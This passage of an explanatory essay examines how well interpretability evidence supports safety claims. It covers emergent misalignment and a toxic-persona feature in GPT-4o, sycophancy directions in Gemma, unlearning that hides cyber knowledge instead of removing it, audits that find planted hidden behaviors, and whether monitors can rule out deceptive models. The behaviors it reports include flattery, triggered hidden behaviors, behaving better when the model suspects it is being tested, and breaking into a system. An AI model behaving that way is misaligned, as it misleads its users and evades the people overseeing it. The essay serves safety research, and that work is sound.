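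Removing a fact can also take many neurons. Shone and Dunlap tried to make a model lose 18 facts by removing neurons, and for 15 of them they had to remove between 44 and 273, according to *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. When they intervened on the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez. That answer fits the related information it still had, since both were Latin American writers. Checking only that "García Márquez" had disappeared would miss how much of that information remained.

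### A feature for a misaligned persona

In some cases one direction does have a strong and well-tested effect. Fine-tuning a finished model, which means training it further, on bad material from a narrow area, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, may lead it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This surprising result is called emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for its cause in GPT-4o.

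The OpenAI team used a dictionary of learned features to compare activations before and after the fine-tuning. They took the features whose activity had risen most and tested each one by adding its direction to the model's activations. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. The feature also distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones. In some models trained on a mixture of good and bad data, its activity rose before the team's standard questions revealed any misalignment.

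The team moved the feature in both directions, which is good evidence for a control claim, and the comparison between models supports a signal claim. The word "control" in the title could suggest a stronger claim than these. The paper describes several persona features, including some related to sarcasm, so the toxic persona isn't the only route to misaligned answers. The dictionary was trained on the model before fine-tuning, so it is suited to finding old features that fine-tuning has strengthened but could miss a direction that fine-tuning created.

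A separate study of a smaller open model both supports and limits the result. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, took a direction from one misaligned version of Qwen2.5-14B and used it to suppress misalignment in versions trained on other data. Different kinds of bad training data therefore seem to produce similar internal representations of misalignment. The researchers also produced a misaligned model by adding nine very simple components to the weights. Six contributed to general misalignment, while two contributed only on the topic of the training data. A monitor for the general direction might therefore miss bad advice on that topic.

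Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also find that fine-tuning a model into emergent misalignment or other behaviors reuses functions its neurons already had. That fits OpenAI's account of a persona that existed before the fine-tuning. But it makes removing the neurons less attractive, because they may still serve their original function on ordinary text.

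The OpenAI team found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behavior. It isn't clear whether so little training erases the persona or makes the model less likely to use it. To support the claim that the persona was erased, someone would have to try to bring the misaligned behavior back and fail.

### Flattery as a direction and as a computation

A behavior can be easy to steer with a few directions even when no small set of heads produces it. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied sycophancy in Google's Gemma-2-9B-it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. They wrote 948 situations with some social pressure to agree, and ran the model on each with a neutral system prompt and with prompts for three personas. One persona agrees out of warmth, one flatters to win approval, and one gives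 way to avoid conflict.

They isolated what a persona adds by subtracting the activations of the neutral run from those of the persona run on the same situation. Then they found the eight directions along which these differences varied most and added the persona's average difference along those directions to neutral runs. This recovered 98% of the shift in behavior that the persona prompt produced for flattery, 86% for warmth, and 40% for conflict avoidance.

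They also ablated attention heads in six layers, 96 heads in all. Ablating 26 of them did selectively more damage to warmth. No head had this effect for flattery, though flattery was the easiest of the three personas to reproduce with a few directions. Jain and colleagues conclude that flattery has a compact representation but that general-purpose heads compute it. The abstract's phrase "distinct attention circuitry" fits the warmth persona much better than the other two. The main reservation is that they tested only a seventh of the heads in Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers with 16 heads each, so a head that specializes in flattery could be in one of the other 36 layers.

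Removal gave a very different result from injection. When they removed the directions from persona runs at the last token, the disruption was below 7% for every persona, and below 1% for flattery at the layer they used for this comparison. They take this as a sign of redundancy, which is plausible. But the two percentages use different yardsticks. The injection score is a share of the persona's own effect, while the removal score is

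$$\text{necessity} = \frac{D_{\text{directions}} - D_{\text{random}}}{D_{\text{whole layer}} - D_{\text{random}}}$$

where $D$ is the change in the model's next-token probabilities after removing the directions, removing random directions, or setting the whole layer to zero.

Zeroing a layer removes far more than flattery. Suppose zeroing the layer changes the predictions by 5.01, removing the flattery directions changes them by 0.05, and removing random directions changes them by 0.01. Subtracting the random baseline from the other two gives a score of 0.04 / 5.00, or 0.8%. If the flattery prompt had changed the predictions by only about 0.05, removing the flattery directions could have eliminated its whole effect and still scored 0.8%. The low score shows that these directions matter little compared with everything else the layer carries, but it doesn't by itself show that flattery survives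 without them.

A more immediate problem for a monitor is that activations and text can indicate different forms of sycophancy. With the neutral prompt, the model's activations at one middle layer were closest to conflict avoidance in 84.7% of cases, while its written answers most often resembled flattery. A monitor trained on activations would classify the sycophancy differently from an evaluator who read the answers, and neither would necessarily be wrong. The persona prompts may also have made the forms look more distinct than they are. In situations without a persona prompt, classifiers still separated the three forms with 96.7% accuracy at the same layer. But classifiers trained in one setting and tested in the other were less accurate, reaching 81.7% at a later layer after a correction for the overall difference between the settings.

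### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Unlearning is training meant to make a model forget something, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. It may lead people to claim that the knowledge has been removed, and the usual evidence is a low score on questions about the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to forget the material covered by WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. They conclude that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

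Shone and Dunlap's first evidence comes from changing how the test is scored. Normally the model picks one of four letters, and some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap also dropped the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each answer. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning, ifeng.com reports. These models had evidently lost some of their ability to pick the right letter but kept the information needed to recognize the answer.

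The models' internals suggested that the methods hid it in two ways. In one group of methods, text about cybersecurity acts like a backdoor trigger and disrupts the model's later computation. This group included some of the methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test. In the other group, the right answer seems to form partway through the network, and late changes suppress it before the output. These methods raised the activations of some neurons that are active on nearly all text, usually by a factor of 3 to 50.

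Causal tests support this account. In some of the models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, unlearning had shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions in one shared direction. Removing that shift raised the share of questions with the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

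There is good evidence that changing the few dozen neurons brings the cybersecurity answers back. These neurons are better described as part of what suppresses the answers, and a label such as "hacking-knowledge neurons" would falsely imply that they store the knowledge. The results also don't show whether the nine models that failed the new scoring test lost their knowledge or still have it, hidden in a way that this scoring doesn't reveal.

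Other researchers had reached a similar conclusion without looking inside the network. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts they were supposed to have unlearned, then tested them on others that couldn't be inferred from the first set. Accuracy returned to as much as 88% of its level before unlearning. In *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at Microsoft found that standard tests can overstate forgetting, because different questions and strategic prompts recover information. Their recovery rate reached 84.3% in the most favorable tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

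A single successful recovery refutes a claim that knowledge was removed. A failed attempt supports the claim only to the extent that the attempt was thorough, and the researcher may always have missed another way to elicit the knowledge. Suppression may still be useful to a developer who wants to stop ordinary users from getting dangerous answers. It becomes a problem when the developer tells others that the model no longer has the knowledge.

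### Finding hidden behaviors

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to look for undisclosed behaviors that someone had trained into a model. An auditor compared each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and looked for changes that suggested a new behavior. This method depends less on neurons having well-defined roles than unlearning does, because a neuron only has to give the auditor a lead to check by other means.

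According to 凤凰网, the test used 68 sets of fine-tuning changes, 58 with a hidden behavior and 10 without. Some of the models gave hints about a secret word without ever stating it. Another would bring up Israeli food only if the prompt placed it in 2027, so none of its answers to the audit's prompts showed anything unusual. The auditor was Claude Opus 5.5, which received no description of the training. It examined each of the 58 models three times with each set of tools:

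| What the auditor could use | Share of audits that identified the behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, plus neuron readings | 75% |

Neuron readings helped the auditor find the 2027 behavior in all three attempts, though the behavior never appeared in an output. This is the strongest result in favor of using neuron roles for safety, because it compares the tool with simpler ones on an important task. But the test used models in which researchers had planted every behavior, so they knew the correct answers, and another copy of Claude Opus 5.5 graded the results against those answers. A behavior that arose by accident in ordinary training might leave less obvious changes in the neurons. The method also requires the original model for comparison.

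Even a 75% success rate gives weak support for an absence claim. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behavior, and that the auditor finds such behaviors 75% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance of a hidden behavior is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.25}{0.1 \times 0.25 + 0.9} \approx 2.7\%$$

The drop from 10% to 2.7% is a real improvement. If two more audits found nothing and their errors were independent, the chance would fall to about 0.2%. But three audits with the same tools would probably miss the same behaviors. If the auditor missed a behavior in the neuron readings because another part of the network produced it, the auditor would probably miss it again, and the chance could stay near 2.7% however often the audit was repeated.

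Neurons gave mixed results in simpler monitoring. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, choosing them without labeled examples, by what activates them and what they write. These neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. For steering a model's behavior, they did about as well as trained methods. Neuron roles would therefore be more useful for detecting a behavior that nobody has labeled, since a developer with good labels might get a better detector by training a classifier instead.

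### How much a partial handle is worth

Much of the hope for interpretability has been that it could show that a model lacks dangerous behaviors. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei (2025) wrote that developers struggle to rule out such behaviors because they can't see how models work inside. On this view, a deceptive model could learn to give evaluators the answers they want, but disguising the computation behind those answers would be much harder.

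Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once found this argument convincing but later argued against it. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), he points out that its proponents demand rigor from tests on outputs but overlook equally serious problems with tests on internals. Superposition and errors in the tools limit what researchers can conclude even about a model that isn't hiding anything. He thinks it is especially hard to prove that a network has no deception circuit, asking, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" He doubts that either kind of test can provide high reliability for a system much more intelligent than people, where high reliability means something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

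A commenter on the post proposed getting around this by understanding 99.9% of a model, then running only that part and leaving out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another commenter agreed in principle but knew of no explanation that accounted for more than 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it covered. Bushnaq and colleagues have since decomposed a whole small model, but the necessary pieces alone predicted text noticeably worse than the original. People also disagree about what "understood" means. Someone can label each learned feature, run the model on those features alone and get good predictions, even though the exact strengths of the features carry information that the labels leave out.

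Nanda still wants people to use interpretability alongside other methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning or setting up situations that tempt it to misbehave. Its value then depends on whether it fails in different cases from the others, which is also why repeated audits with one set of tools add so little. He says he isn't very confident about the long run, partly because large numbers of AIs doing research might find methods that people haven't.

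DeepMind's team has since organized its work around this position. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving particular safety problems and measuring whether the methods help. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda gave the example of Anthropic's work on models that represent their situation as a test. Such a model may behave better than it would in real use. Steering Claude Sonnet along a simple direction did more to counter this representation than complicated methods did, and it did not require knowing which heads computed the representation or whether they did anything else.

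Anthropic's own practice has moved the same way. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so a fluent description could be wrong. The team therefore checked its findings with other methods, including changes to the prompts. In this kind of audit, the descriptions help investigators decide what to check, and those checks supply most of the evidence.

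In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding networks by dividing them into components. The team now prioritizes catching misaligned behavior that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of past behavior. This change is urgent because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

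These priorities mostly require signal and control claims. An investigator who asks why a model broke into a real system already knows that it did, and needs to find what contributed to the break-in on that occasion. Redundancy can still mislead the investigator, but a partial answer may be enough to guide a fix. Certifying that the next model will never do the same thing would require a different kind of evidence, and certification isn't the main goal of either Nanda's team or Lindsey's. The case for partial handles and the case against certification are therefore largely compatible, but they conflict when someone treats a monitor's lack of alerts as proof of safety.

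### Wording a careful claim

A claim that a component is responsible for a behavior can be checked once it specifies the behavior, the inputs, the comparison and which components were removed together. "The toxic persona feature causes misalignment" specifies only the behavior, and only loosely. A claim closer to the evidence is that, in GPT-4o models fine-tuned on narrow bad data, subtracting this feature's direction reduced harmful answers to a set of open-ended questions, compared with the same models without steering. A claim that misalignment depends on the feature would also need to include what happened when the other persona features were suppressed with it.

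No list of joint removals will be complete. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads and 487,344 sets of three, and a researcher could test all of these on a short task. But Llama 3.1 8B has more than 100 billion pairs of neurons. The claim should therefore also state how the researcher chose the combinations to test. Removing random sets gives weak evidence against a backup, while removing the parts whose effects grow after the first removal is a stronger test.

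The same details help with the claims that safety decisions most often rely on:

| Loose claim | More careful claim |
|---|---|
| "These heads produce the correct name." | "In GPT-2 small, zeroing the three name movers lowered the logit difference on the test sentences from 2.57 to 2.29. Zeroing eight known backups as well lowered it to 1.27." |
| "Unlearning removed the model's knowledge of cyberattacks." | "On WMDP-cyber, the model now picks the right letter about as often as guessing. We also compared the probabilities of the full answers, retrained the model on related facts, and undid the largest changes to its neurons, with these results." |
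| "The monitor was silent, so the model wasn't deceptive." | "The monitor catches this share of the deceptive answers in our test set, with this rate of false alarms. It was silent on these inputs. We searched for deceptive answers that it misses, using these methods, and found this many." |
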